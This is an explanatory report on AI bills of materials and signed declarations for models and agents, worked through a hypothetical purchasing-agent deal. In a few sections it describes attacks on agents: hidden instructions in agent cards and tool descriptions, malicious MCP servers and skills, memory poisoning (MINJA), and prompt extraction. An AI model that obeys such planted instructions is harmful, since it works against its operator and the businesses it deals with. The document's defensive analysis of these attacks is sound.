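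Most of the fields that SPDX requires for a model hold information the seller could look up on the model hub. The fields from which the seller could learn something new, such as training data and known limitations, are mostly optional.

| Field | Class | What the seller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Digests of the weights, tokenizer and configuration | Recomputable from the files | Hash the files |
| Number of parameters, layers, vocabulary size | Recomputable from the files | Read them from the weights and configuration |
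| Chat template, type of quantisation | Recomputable from the files | Compare them with the downloaded files |
| Score on a public benchmark | Recomputable from the files, approximately | Run the test again |
| Producer of the model | Checkable against a third party's record | Check the signature's certificate and the hub account |
| Version, download location, release time | Checkable against a third party's record | Look at the hub's history and the time in the public log |
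| Declared licence | Checkable against a third party's record | Read the licence on the hub |
| Software libraries and their known vulnerabilities | Checkable against a third party's record | Search the package registry and vulnerability databases |
| Security certification | Checkable against a third party's record | Ask the body that issued it |
| Name and digest of a public dataset | Checkable against a third party's record | Compare them with the site that hosts it |
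| Use of that dataset in training | Resting on the author's word | Ask the producer |
| Data cleaning, training steps, energy used in training | Resting on the author's word | Ask the producer for records |
| Sensitive personal data in a private dataset | Resting on the author's word | Ask the producer |
| Intended use, limitations, effects on groups | Resting on the author's word | Test a few of the stated limits |
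| Degree of autonomy, infrastructure, uptime | Resting on the author's word | Ask the operator |
| Completeness of the whole list | Resting on the author's word | Look for parts that are obviously missing |

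## Whether a signed bill of materials is true

A valid signature on a BOM shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the entries are true or that the list is complete. If Fennel signed a BOM that gave M ten times its real number of parameters, verification would still pass. A false list of training data is harder to catch than a false parameter count, because the seller can't check it against M's files.

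### Wrong lists with valid signatures

Suppose Fennel trained M on D, a public dataset, and E, a collection of customer emails it had no permission to use. It could hide E by knowingly giving a false list that names D and another public dataset, F, which it never used.

Fennel could also list only D. Every entry would then be true, and if E came to light, Fennel could answer that it never claimed the list was complete. SPDX 3.0 partly addresses this with an optional field in which the author can mark each relationship as complete, incomplete or "no assertion". If Fennel signs a `trainedOn` relationship that is marked complete but leaves out E, it has made a false statement. Without that mark, the seller should assume that the list covers only some of the training data.

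Fennel can also sign a false BOM by mistake. Suppose it trained M on D alone, but the employee who filled in the BOM copied the model card of B, the model that M descends from. The signed BOM then lists B's training data and benchmark score as M's.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, audited the documentation of 26 models that write code, from 10 publishers, and followed the links in each model card. Several links led to a document about something else:

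- The cards of Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeQwen1.5 link to code repositories that now have new names and describe Qwen3 models.
- A metadata tag on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 points to an earlier paper on a technique, DeepSeekMoE, instead of the model's own report.
- The card of the largest StarCoder2 model links to a paper that gives carbon emissions only for the two smaller ones.
- The card of one Code Llama model gives 65.3 tonnes of CO₂ for training nine models, while the paper, updated later, gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve.

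Someone who compiled a BOM from these documents could sign a wrong figure in good faith. Xu and colleagues recommend that a BOM record which model and release each linked document describes.

### Documents copied from the hub

An author who writes a BOM by hand chooses every entry, so all of these errors are possible. Several programs fill in entries automatically. *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) presents one that takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, fetches its metadata and model card, and copies what it recognises into the matching CycloneDX fields. It also adds any datasets named in the metadata as components, using the hub's information about each. OWASP offers a similar generator that also scores each BOM for completeness.

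Neither program observes M's training. If Fennel's card lists D and F, the generated BOM lists D and F. The seller could run OWASP's generator itself, get the same datasets as in Northgate's BOM, and mistake the result for a second source, when both lists would have come from Fennel's model card.

Generators also miss true information. Xu and colleagues give the example of OLMo 2, whose technical paper reports that pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model used 131 megawatt-hours of energy. OWASP's generator found the paper but still reported the energy figure as missing, because it records the link without reading the paper. Only 9 of the 26 models in Xu and colleagues' audit declared any datasets in the metadata field that generators read. Six of those nine were instruction-tuned models, and five of the six listed only the data for the later stages of training. A BOM generated from one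 of those five entries would omit most of the training data, though nobody had tried to conceal it.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the largest count of generated BOMs. The researchers ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7. Every BOM gave the model's name, type and version, and 73 percent gave a licence. Datasets were listed in 39 percent, technical limitations in 17 percent and a safety assessment in 10 percent.

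Some of these gaps come from the generator, which found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. But when D'Avino and colleagues counted section headings in the 10,000 most downloaded model cards, 699 had "Uses" and another 587 had "intended uses & limitations". Many of those models must have been in the later study too, so the generator probably can't read such sections or doesn't put them in the field that Erfan and colleagues checked. They acknowledge that its extraction logic may have affected their results.

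The score measures only whether a field has been filled in. Nearly every BOM had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A producer that leaves the training data blank because it isn't sure scores lower than one that names the wrong dataset. Many of the 269 models with the top score were quantised copies of well-known models. Their makers may have kept the original's model card, so the high score may reflect how well somebody else documented a different set of files.

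Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, built a generator for the company that develops the model. It takes settings and test results from the company's experiment-tracking software, and a language model writes the descriptive entries from the code and documentation. They tried it on eight open-source projects and rated the 124 resulting fields themselves, 59 percent as free of errors and 32 percent as having minor omissions. The entries taken from the tracking software were consistently right. The language model sometimes invented facts, and an invented limitation in a signed BOM would look the same to the seller as a real one.

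In their 2024 case study at a multinational company, Rajbahadur and colleagues could automatically fill only 40 percent of the SPDX fields for outside suppliers' models from hubs and websites. For ordinary software, *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that most studies of BOM generators found inaccuracies, and that some also examined how much the output of different generators varies for the same project.

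### Recording the training as it happens

The alternative is for somebody other than the producer to record the training while it runs. AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University, does this. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a training service that works as follows:

1. The producer uploads a dataset, a model to train and the settings, such as the number of passes through the data. It can't upload code of its own.
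2. The service runs the training in an isolated container and records the inputs, the settings, the software environment and the results.
3. It computes SHA-256 digests of the datasets, the trained model and the other files, and writes them into a signed in-toto record.
4. It generates a CycloneDX BOM that refers to this record, and signs the BOM too.

If Fennel had trained M this way and uploaded both D and E, it could not have left E out of the list, because the service writes it. The seller would check the signature with the service's public key and compare the digests with M's files.

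The seller would then be trusting whoever runs the service instead of Fennel, and would be no better off if Fennel ran it. One key signs everything, so the service's staff, or a thief who copied the key, could sign a BOM for a training run that never happened. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

In tests with tiny models on one computer with a consumer graphics card, generating the BOM averaged between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. That is about 3 percent of the shortest job and under 0.2 percent of the longest. Hashing a 10-terabyte dataset at 1 GB a second would take almost three hours, which is still short compared with weeks of training.

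The evidence on tampering is thinner. Vandendriessche and colleagues write that their system "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts", but their security evaluation describes types of attack and defences against them, without reporting a series of attempted attacks and a success rate. The claim is still believable for finished files, since any change alters the digest. Testing whether a determined attacker could break out of the container or get at the key would have been more useful, and the paper lists both as remaining risks. It also says that harmful but correctly formatted data would go unnoticed.

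Fennel could still mislead the seller without breaking anything. It could upload E under the name "D", and the service would record E's digest beside the wrong name. If D is public, the seller can catch this by comparing digests. Fennel would be harder to catch if it trained B on E in private, uploaded the result as the starting model, and had the service train it briefly on D. The BOM would truthfully list the starting model and D, but not E. The seller's only clue would be that the starting model's digest didn't match the published B's. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking the BOMs of successive models to future work.

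Fennel couldn't have used the service, which currently supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow. Producers of language models usually rely on their own training code, which the service excludes because that code could falsify the record.

| How the BOM came about | Fennel lists F instead of E | Fennel leaves out E | Fennel copies B's card by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Nothing prevents it | Nothing prevents it | Nothing prevents it |
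| Generated from the hub | The generator repeats it | The generator repeats it | The generator repeats it |
| Recorded during training | Prevented for data used in the recorded run | Prevented for that run, but not for earlier training | Prevented for recorded entries, but not for descriptions that Fennel adds |

### What 98.7 percent measures

The highest accuracy figure for an AI BOM, a "reproducibility fidelity" of 98.7 percent, comes from Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*. They worked on secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. Their programs recorded the libraries, container images and model file that each analysis used. To measure this fidelity, they rebuilt the software from those records at four separate sites and compared the components'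 hashes.

This does test whether part of a BOM is true. If the list lacked a library or named the wrong version, the rebuilt software would differ from the original. The result suggests that a program can list an AI system's software almost completely. But when they used the lists to look up known security flaws, they found only 91.4 percent of them. They attribute the misses mainly to components missing from the lists and to unclear version numbers.

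Radanliev and colleagues evaluated their own system and don't report how many components they compared, so a reader can't tell what the missing 1.3 percent consists of. They attribute the differences in one place to operating system libraries that had changed version, and in another to sites that blocked an outside lookup service. They describe the test environment as simulated but later also mention sites of Britain's National Health Service.

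The 98.7 percent figure does not show whether a BOM's training data entry is true. The entry gives a dataset's name and identifier, and the software rebuilds equally well if they are false. The study did not test whether the system would catch a false entry. Its validation program found every fault in 25 test files, but these were faults of form, such as a missing digest or an invalid date. The version printed in the paper would accept any dataset name. It also accepts the paper's own example, which gives the model the type `ai-model`, although CycloneDX has no such type.

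### What a false statement costs its author

The signature is mainly useful after somebody discovers that a BOM is false. Suppose the seller has kept Fennel's signed list of D and F, and a lawsuit reveals that Fennel used E. Fennel can't claim that the seller made up the list. An unsigned model card is much weaker evidence, because its author can edit it at any time. The seller has to keep its own copy of the signed file, because the public log doesn't store it. Fennel could still claim that a thief had used its account, but it would have to explain why it didn't report the entry in the log.

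Signatures also help if Fennel tells different people different things. If it signs a list of D and F for the seller and a list of D and E for another customer, and marks both as complete, anyone with both files can prove, without Fennel's training records, that at least one is false.

The signature doesn't show whether Fennel lied or made a mistake. The sensible first step is to ask for a correction, which an honest producer can sign the same day. If Fennel refuses, the seller can stop accepting its signatures, as the Coalition for Secure AI's claimant model prescribes. That would hurt a company with many customers and a reputation built over years, but would barely affect somebody who opened an account last week and can open another.

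Contracts can add a cost for false declarations, though probably not for Fennel. The seller has no contract with Fennel, and open licences such as Apache 2.0 provide the work without warranty, so the seller would need a promise from Northgate or the manufacturer. Northgate could reasonably guarantee the digests of the files it runs and the spending limit in its prompt. It would probably vouch for Fennel's training data only "to the best of its knowledge", which is fair, since it cannot check that data.

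The contract should also set the consequence of a false declaration. If Fennel hid E, a seller of laptops has probably lost nothing and would have trouble claiming damages. A clause that ends the thirty days' credit at once if the declaration is false avoids the need to prove a loss. Without it, the seller depends on general law. Many legal systems let a party undo a contract that it entered because of a false statement, and most treat a deliberate lie more severely than a mistake, but the conditions vary by country.

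### What EU law requires

The G7 agencies' list of elements for an AI BOM is not binding, but two EU regulations require similar documents. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software. Its Annex I requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials in a common machine-readable format. The bill must cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components the product uses directly. The annex doesn't mention training data. Article 53 of the AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models.

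| Document | Who must produce it | Who can see it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturers of products with software sold in the EU | Market surveillance authorities on request; users only if the manufacturer chooses | December 11, 2027 |
| Technical documentation (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2, 2025 |
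| Information on capabilities and limitations (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models | Firms that build the model into their own AI systems | August 2, 2025 |
| Summary of training content (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models | Everyone | August 2, 2025 |

Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers of models with open licences and public weights don't have to produce the technical documentation or the information for other firms, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary.

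The laptop deal mostly falls outside these rules. Northgate runs its agent as a service and doesn't sell it as a product, so the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply to it. Fennel made M by fine-tuning B. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a model generally counts as a provider only if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few fine-tuners come close, so the public summary would probably cover B's training data and omit D and E.

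Neither regulation requires anyone to sign these documents or gives the seller a right to see Northgate's BOM, but both punish false statements to the authorities. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, incorrect or misleading answers to an authority's request can bring a fine of up to 5 million euros or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model that gives the Commission false information on request risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover. The seller would benefit only indirectly, because a provider that has to give an authority the true list takes a bigger risk by signing a different one for customers.

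### If nobody finds out

All of these penalties depend on somebody discovering the falsehood. Let g be what Fennel gains by hiding E and L what it would lose if somebody proved that it had lied. Let d be the chance that somebody discovers E, and a the chance that they can then prove Fennel signed the false list. Leaving conscience aside, lying pays if

g > d × a × L

Suppose g is 100,000 euros, L is 2 million euros and d is 2 percent. Without a signature, a might be a half, which makes Fennel's expected loss 20,000 euros. The signature raises a to nearly 1 and the expected loss to nearly 40,000 euros. That is still less than g, so Fennel does better by lying. The signature doesn't help anyone discover E.

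The usual reply is that a false BOM can be discovered without the seller's help. An employee may talk, a customer may recognise one of its own e-mails in M's output, or a court may order Fennel to hand over its records. Everyone who received the same signed BOM can then act on it, so L grows with the number of recipients, and the signed file is still evidence years later. This argument holds for a producer that expects to be in business for years, but not for one that plans to disappear, and thirty days' credit runs out long before most lawsuits begin.

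The reply also works better for some claims than for others. If Fennel overstated M's benchmark score, any customer could rerun the test, so d is high and the signature makes the penalty credible. For training data, d stays low unless somebody has the right to inspect it. Large customers could demand that right in their contracts. In the example, an audit that raised d to just over 5 percent would make lying unprofitable.

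The seller is too small to send auditors to Fennel over forty laptops. It can treat unaudited claims about training data as if the field were blank, and it can ask the manufacturer's bank to guarantee the payment, which protects the seller whether or not the BOM is true.

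## Declaring a whole agent: prompts, tools and hosted models

Suppose the seller gets a second request for laptops from an agent that another firm, Calder, runs. Calder and Northgate both send Fennel's signed manifest for M, and both declarations are honest. The two agents still behave differently:

| | Northgate's agent | Calder's agent | Why the seller cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | At most 50,000 euros an order | No limit | The customer may refuse to honor a huge order |
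| Payment tool | An employee approves payments over 5,000 euros | Pays at once | Nobody checks a mistaken order before the money moves |
| Permissions | Can make payments | Can make and reverse payments | The seller may ship the laptops and then lose the money |
| Memory | Empty | A note that this seller gives discounts at the end of a quarter | Calder's agent bargains harder in September |

Fennel's manifest covers none of this. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) points out that a list of software may show that an agent uses a browser library, but not whether it can send an email without approval. An agent's powers can also grow while its model and code stay the same, for example if its operator adds a tool or removes an approval step. The paper calls this "authority drift".

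### Two designs for an agent's bill of materials

Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM), which would list everything that influences an agent's behaviour as it runs. Part of one for Northgate's agent might look like this, in a simplified layout with invented digests:

```
model-id           M, Fennel Labs      required
model-version      1.0                 required
model-hash         bb22                optional
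sysprompt-hash     5a90                required
sysprompt-origin   operator            required
memory-init-hash   c41d                optional
tool-name          catalogue-search    required
tool-version       3.1                 required
manifest-sig       (tool's signature)  optional
last-audit         2026-05-12          optional
```

The ABOM also has fields for a tool's digest and permissions, the fine-tuning data and the software packages. It requires the prompt's digest, but the model's is optional. That makes sense for a model whose weights are secret, but it lets Northgate identify M by name and version alone. When the model's digest is present, it covers only the weights, not the chat template. The ABOM has no field for whether a person must approve a payment.

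Chu calls the ABOM a conceptual specification. The supplementary material includes a schema, a program that checks documents against it, and 12 unit tests. Such tests can check whether the program rejects a badly formed document, but not whether the fields are enough to describe a real agent.

AgentRiskBOM, the design by Dutta and Moharir, does cover approval. It refers to existing BOMs for software and models, and adds ten groups of fields about the deployed agent. The ones that matter most to the seller cover three subjects:

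- **Authority:** how far the agent acts alone, its riskiest tool and the scope of its credentials.
- **Approval:** which actions need a person's consent, and whether there is an emergency stop.
- **Audit:** whether the operator logs prompts, tool calls and approvals, how long it keeps the logs, and whether anyone could tamper with them.

Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format, including AutoGPT, Cline and MetaGPT, and all 13 descriptions passed the format's automatic check. They then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their comparison program identified every one. This is a modest result, because they changed only fields that the program compares. The program couldn't detect a tool that Northgate had added to the agent but not to its AgentRiskBOM.

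The AgentRiskBOM paper also compares its format with older kinds of BOM on 16 capabilities. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, and the older formats scored between 1 and 2. But the comparison uses the paper's own list of capabilities, and every older format got zero on 13 of them. One of the 13 is the agent's level of autonomy, for which SPDX deserved half a point because it has a yes-or-no field.

A program also rated each agent's risk. When Dutta and Moharir rated the agents again with a different formula, the ranking was similar (a correlation of 0.73), but only 46 percent of the agents stayed in the same one of five risk categories. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the ratings to decide which agents to review first, not to certify them. The seller should therefore ignore a statement that an agent is "moderate risk" and read the fields about payments and approval.

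The agents scored poorly on whether someone could reconstruct an incident afterwards. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. A seller in a dispute with such an agent's operator might find that no useful log exists.

Neither design is a standard. Northgate can already put much of this information in an ordinary BOM, because SPDX and CycloneDX can both list a prompt as a file with a digest. An approval rule would have to go into a comment or a custom property that the seller's software may not be able to interpret. Dutta and Moharir suggest turning their fields into an agent profile that refers to the existing formats.

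### Signed agent cards

Operators can already use one signed description of an agent, the agent card from the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. A2A lets agents from different firms exchange messages and tasks. An agent that accepts requests publishes a card, a short file that other agents read before contacting it. Google started A2A, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. The first stable version came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026).

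The A2A agent card gives the agent's name, version and web addresses, the firm behind it, how to log in and what the agent can do. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists all of the card's fields, and none is for the model, the system prompt, the tools or the memory. The omission is deliberate, as the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says agents should be able to work together without access to one another's internal state, memory or tools.

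The protocol also requires a card from the wrong party in the laptop deal. Only an agent that receives requests has to publish one. Northgate's purchasing agent sends the request, so only the seller's agent needs a card.

Northgate could publish an AI BOM anyway and put a link to it, along with its digest, in one of the card's extensions, which can hold any data. The card's signature would cover the extension. Northgate could also put the extension in the extended card, a fuller version that A2A agents can restrict to logged-in clients. Either way, the seller's software would have to be able to interpret the extension.

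Signing a card is optional. An operator that wants to sign goes through these steps:

1. It removes the signatures field and certain fields that have only default values.
2. It puts the rest into a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces.
3. It signs the result together with a short header. The header names the key and may give a web address for the public key.
4. It adds the signature to the card.

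The specification is slightly inconsistent about the first step. Under its detailed rules, a required field stays even if it is empty, but under its shorter instructions, every field with a default value is removed. If Northgate leaves the card's description blank, a program that follows the shorter instructions drops the field and one that follows the detailed rules keeps it. The two programs produce different bytes, so the signature fails even though nobody changed the card.

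A signed card also leaves the seller with the problem of getting the right public key, as a bare key on a model does. Bernstein's *A2A v1.0*, the documentation of one agent project, describes a server that publishes the card and the keys side by side, so an intruder could replace both. AG2's *Card Signing*, from a framework for building agents, describes a signature that ties the card to "a key the client already trusts".

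The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* advertises signed cards as a form of identity verification. Ghumare (2026) says more cautiously in *A2A v1.0* that signing protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish identity.

Ghumare also describes two attacks that the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified. In the first, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the web address, so that requests go to the attacker. A signature stops this if the client already has the right key. In the second, the card's text contains hidden instructions for the AI model that reads it. A signature doesn't help if the card's owner wrote them. An AI BOM could also contain hidden instructions, so if the seller uses its own agent to read Northgate's documents, the agent should treat every description in them as untrusted text.

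Some software drops the signature. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed card with only five fields, none of them for signatures. Copying the original signature to the trimmed card wouldn't work, because that signature covers the full card.

### Signed tools and skills

Tools affect an agent partly through their descriptions, which the purchasing agent loads into M's context when it starts. A malicious tool server can therefore put instructions there before the first message arrives. According to Chu, a preprint by Hou and colleagues found such instructions in 5 percent of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers it analysed, though Chu calls the figures preliminary. Liu and colleagues found 47 servers on public registries that stole credentials, ran outsiders' code or altered results.

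A tool's maker could sign the tool's description, and Chu's ABOM has an optional field for that signature. Li and Gao propose making the exchange of authenticated descriptions between tool servers and agents part of MCP. Northgate would then know that the catalogue search tool comes from the expected maker.

NVIDIA's signatures on skills cover the written instructions as well as the scripts. Chu cites Qu and colleagues, who show that one malicious skill in a shared registry can reach every agent that installs skills automatically. Comparing digests wouldn't reveal this attack, because every agent receives exactly the file the registry published.

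| Document | What the signature covers | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest for M | The weights, tokenizer and configuration | Fennel |
| AI BOM, with or without the new agent fields | Everything Northgate wrote about the agent | Northgate |
| Agent card | Every field except the signatures | Whoever publishes the card, here Northgate |
| Tool description | The text that M reads | The tool's maker |
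| Tool package from npm | The record of how a workflow built the package | That workflow, through Sigstore |
| Skill from NVIDIA | All the files in the skill's folder | NVIDIA |

Northgate can collect the other parties' signatures and list them in its own BOM. The seller can then verify the skill with NVIDIA and the model with Fennel, but only Northgate vouches that these parts make up its agent.

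### A closed model behind an API

Suppose Northgate replaces M with Q, a closed model from a company named Halden. Northgate sends text to Halden's servers and gets text back. It has no weights to hash and no manifest to show. Its BOM can only list the model under the name Halden gives it.

Even the model's name can be ambiguous, because providers often offer both a general name that always points to the current version and dated names for particular versions. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, therefore has separate fields for the model an agent requested and the model that answered. In its example, the agent requests "claude-opus-4-8" and gets "claude-opus-4-8-20260701". If Northgate declares the general name, its declaration stays the same when Halden switches to a new version, although the agent may start to bargain differently.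 Northgate should declare the dated name and configure the agent to request it.

Chu suggests that the provider, Halden, sign a certificate that ties the name "Q, version of July 1" to a particular address on its servers. Northgate would put that certificate where M's digest would have gone. Chu compares this to a website certificate, which ties a domain name to a public key, and says the certificate makes the list of parts complete for closed models too.

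The certificate protects the seller less than a website certificate protects a browser. A browser connects to the site, and the site has to prove that it holds the matching key. In the laptop deal, only Northgate connects to Halden. Northgate can check that it has reached the right address, but the seller only gets a copy of a certificate that any of Halden's customers could attach. The certificate is still evidence that Halden offers a model with that name and version.

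The certificate also needs a definition of "version". Halden could add a filter, put its own instructions ahead of Northgate's, or reduce the precision of Q's weights to save money, and any of these could change the answers. Chu leaves the full specification, and the question of who would certify providers, to later work.

Halden could also add the digest of Q's files to the certificate. The seller couldn't recompute the digest without the weights but could see whether it changed between two orders. An auditor with access to Halden's systems could later check the files against it.

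An open-weight model on a hosting company's servers raises a similar problem. If Northgate rents access to M, it can still attach Fennel's manifest, but it can't hash the files that the host loaded. Northgate then depends on the host much as the seller depends on Northgate.

### A secret system prompt

Northgate's system prompt might read: "Buy laptops. Spend at most 50,000 euros an order and at most 1,150 euros a laptop." The seller already knows the first limit. Northgate must hide the second, because a seller that knew it would quote 1,150 euros.

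Northgate could publish the prompt's digest and keep the text secret. With p for the prompt and H for the hash function, the digest is

d = H(p)

Nobody can compute p from d, but the seller can guess p. Suppose it has seen an older version of the prompt and knows everything except the price. Forty laptops for at most 50,000 euros can't cost more than 1,250 euros each, so the seller has to try at most 1,250 whole-euro prices. It puts each one into the prompt, hashes the result and compares the hash with d. An ordinary computer finds the right price, 1,150 euros, in well under a second.

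A prompt with many pages of Northgate's own wording is much harder to guess, but that wording may not be secret. Dutta and Moharir cite research in which attackers extracted prompts from real applications. Most of the text may also come from a scaffold's public template. Chu's ABOM asks for a plain SHA-256 digest of the prompt, so short prompts in ABOMs would be open to this kind of guessing.

The remedy is a salt, a random value that Northgate hashes together with the prompt:

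c = H(r ‖ p)

The seller would have to guess r as well as the price. If r is 16 random bytes, it has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Northgate must keep r secret along with the prompt. Websites usually store a password's salt next to its hash, but doing that here would bring the seller back to 1,250 guesses.

The salt also needs a fixed length. Suppose the prompt began "Never pay more than 1,150 euros a laptop." Without an agreed length, Northgate could later claim that "Never" was part of the salt and that the prompt began "pay more than 1,150 euros a laptop", because both readings give the same c.

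The salted digest is a commitment, and Northgate would use it like this:

1. It picks r, computes c and puts c in the BOM that it signs.
2. The seller keeps the signed BOM.
3. If the two fall out over an order, Northgate hands r and p to the seller or to an arbitrator.
4. The recipient computes H(r ‖ p) and compares the result with c.

Until step 3, the seller knows only that Northgate has committed to some text, which could be about anything. Once Northgate reveals it, the seller knows that Northgate committed to this text when it signed the BOM and didn't write a better one after the dispute began. The seller still doesn't know whether the agent ever loaded it.

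Northgate could refuse to reveal anything, perhaps claiming to have lost r, so the contract should treat a refusal as a breach. The contract could also set a disclosure date, such as the day after payment, when the price limit for this order no longer matters.

Northgate should publish the same c while the prompt stays the same, so the seller can see that the prompt hasn't been edited. If Northgate edits the prompt, it needs a new salt. Otherwise, revealing the old prompt and its salt would let the seller guess the new prompt.

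Committing to each line of the prompt separately would let Northgate reveal the 50,000-euro limit and keep the price hidden. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft with an expiry date of September 1, 2026, proposes this for agent cards, where an agent would show some fields and only the hashes of others.

Selective disclosure works well for separate facts, such as a firm's name and address, but poorly for a prompt, because a hidden line could read "ignore the spending limit if the deal is good". The seller would do better to ask an auditor to read the whole prompt and sign a statement about c. Better still, Northgate could have the payment company enforce the limit on the account. The prompt's wording would then matter much less, and the payment company could confirm the limit.

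### Parts that change after signing

Northgate signs its BOM on Monday, and the agent negotiates with the seller on Wednesday. In between, the agent talks to other sellers and stores notes about them. The ABOM's optional memory field holds a digest of the agent's initial memory, so it is out of date as soon as the agent stores a new note.

People outside Northgate can write those notes too. Chu reports that the MINJA attack placed false records in agents' memory using only ordinary queries, and that 98.2 percent of attempts succeeded. A rival seller could do this to the purchasing agent without touching any file that Northgate signed. If the prompt tells the agent to check its notes before every purchase, a false note about a competitor's late deliveries could lose that competitor the order.

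Northgate could sign a new digest of the memory before each deal. The seller would learn that the memory had changed, but not how. Short notes would need a salt for the same reason the prompt does. The rules for memory are easier to declare in advance. For example, Northgate could state that the agent deletes its notes after 30 days and never stores text from a seller's messages.

If the catalogue search runs on another firm's server, Northgate can record its address and the digest of its description, and set up the scaffold to stop if the description changes. But the firm can still change the program behind the description without Northgate's knowledge. Chu describes an incident in which a compromised MCP server for sending email added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages, and an unchanged description wouldn't have revealed that. Chu's claim that nobody could detect such attacks without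 an ABOM goes too far, because a tool server that runs on Northgate's own machine is ordinary software, and an ordinary BOM can list its digest.

| Part | What Northgate can sign on Monday | What can still change by Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Its starting contents, and the rules for adding and deleting notes | The notes |
| Tool on Northgate's machine | The digest of its program | Only the data it reads, if Northgate keeps the program fixed |
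| Tool on another firm's server | Its address and the digest of its description | The program, and the results it returns |
| Closed model | Its dated name and the provider's certificate | Whatever the provider doesn't count as a new version |
| Web pages and seller's messages | A rule about which sites the agent may read | All of the text |

A record made after the work is done can give more detail about the parts in the right-hand column. Kainan and Hershman propose that the operator's software log each session and, when the work is finished, sign a statement that refers to the logs by digest. They designed this for agents that write code, so their main example ties the record to a change in a code repository. They also mention support tickets, and Northgate could tie its record to the order number. The record can list the tools, the policies that the agent read and the model that answered.

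The seller should ask for more than the format requires. A record must name the scaffold (called the harness) and an accountable person, but it can leave out the model, the tools and the logs. If Northgate includes digests of the logs, it can keep the logs private and reveal them in a dispute, as it can with the prompt. Logs that contain whole conversations are practically impossible to guess, so their digests rarely need a salt.

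Northgate also writes this record, so the seller has to take it on trust, as it does the BOM. Kainan and Hershman don't report that their system has been put into operation. If the seller requires a record for every order, it can at least see when one is missing. But the record arrives after the negotiation. It can help the seller decide whether to accept the next order on credit, but it can help with the current order only if the seller waits for it before shipping the laptops.

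## From signed files to the agent that answers

Suppose every signature on Northgate's declaration verifies. The seller still has to get from a set of documents to the agent that is asking it for thirty days' credit, and that takes an argument with six premises:

1. The signature on the declaration is valid.
2. The key behind the signature belongs to Northgate.
3. The digests that Northgate declared for M match the ones that Fennel signed.
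4. Northgate loaded those files.
5. The process that loaded them is answering the seller in this session.
6. Nothing that the declaration leaves out shapes the answers.

If all six are true, the seller is dealing with the agent that Northgate described, but if any one is false, the agent may be a different one.

### What the seller can check without the weights

The seller can check premises 1 to 3 without downloading M. It verifies Northgate's signature, confirms the signing address with the manufacturer and compares Northgate's list of digests with the one in Fennel's signature file.

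Premises 4 to 6 concern a process on a machine that Northgate controls. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a proposal for agent skills, notes that a signed manifest identifies who signed an artifact but doesn't show that the artifact behaves as the manifest claims. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, makes a similar point about signed logs of an agent's actions: "the witness is also the suspect." If Northgate had swapped the model, the same software would still write and sign an orderly log.

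Each of these premises can fail while the others hold. Northgate could download M but load a cheaper model (premise 4). It could run M for most customers and use the cheaper model for this seller (premise 5). M could also answer this seller with an undeclared adapter attached (premise 6).

Premise 6 is the hardest to support because it claims that something doesn't exist. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) lists the parts of a deployed agent. Two of them are easy to forget in a declaration: the documents the agent searches and the postprocessor, code that edits the model's output before anyone else sees it. Northgate can mark its list as complete, but that only lets the seller hold Northgate to that claim later.

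Suppose the seller is certain of premises 1 to 3 and thinks each of the other three has a 5 percent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 15 percent, and about 14 percent if they fail independently. Checking the signatures more carefully would not reduce that chance.

### A swapped model and an outdated declaration

Three measures could make a declaration harder to abuse. A fresh challenge is a random number that the seller sends and the other side must sign immediately. A session-bound key produces signatures that are valid for only one connection. A public log of declarations lets anyone see what an operator has declared and when.

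None of them stops Northgate from declaring M and running a cheaper model, C. Northgate holds the signing key, so it can answer any challenge in any session, and it can log a false declaration as easily as a true one. The log does keep the false declaration on record in case someone later discovers the substitution.

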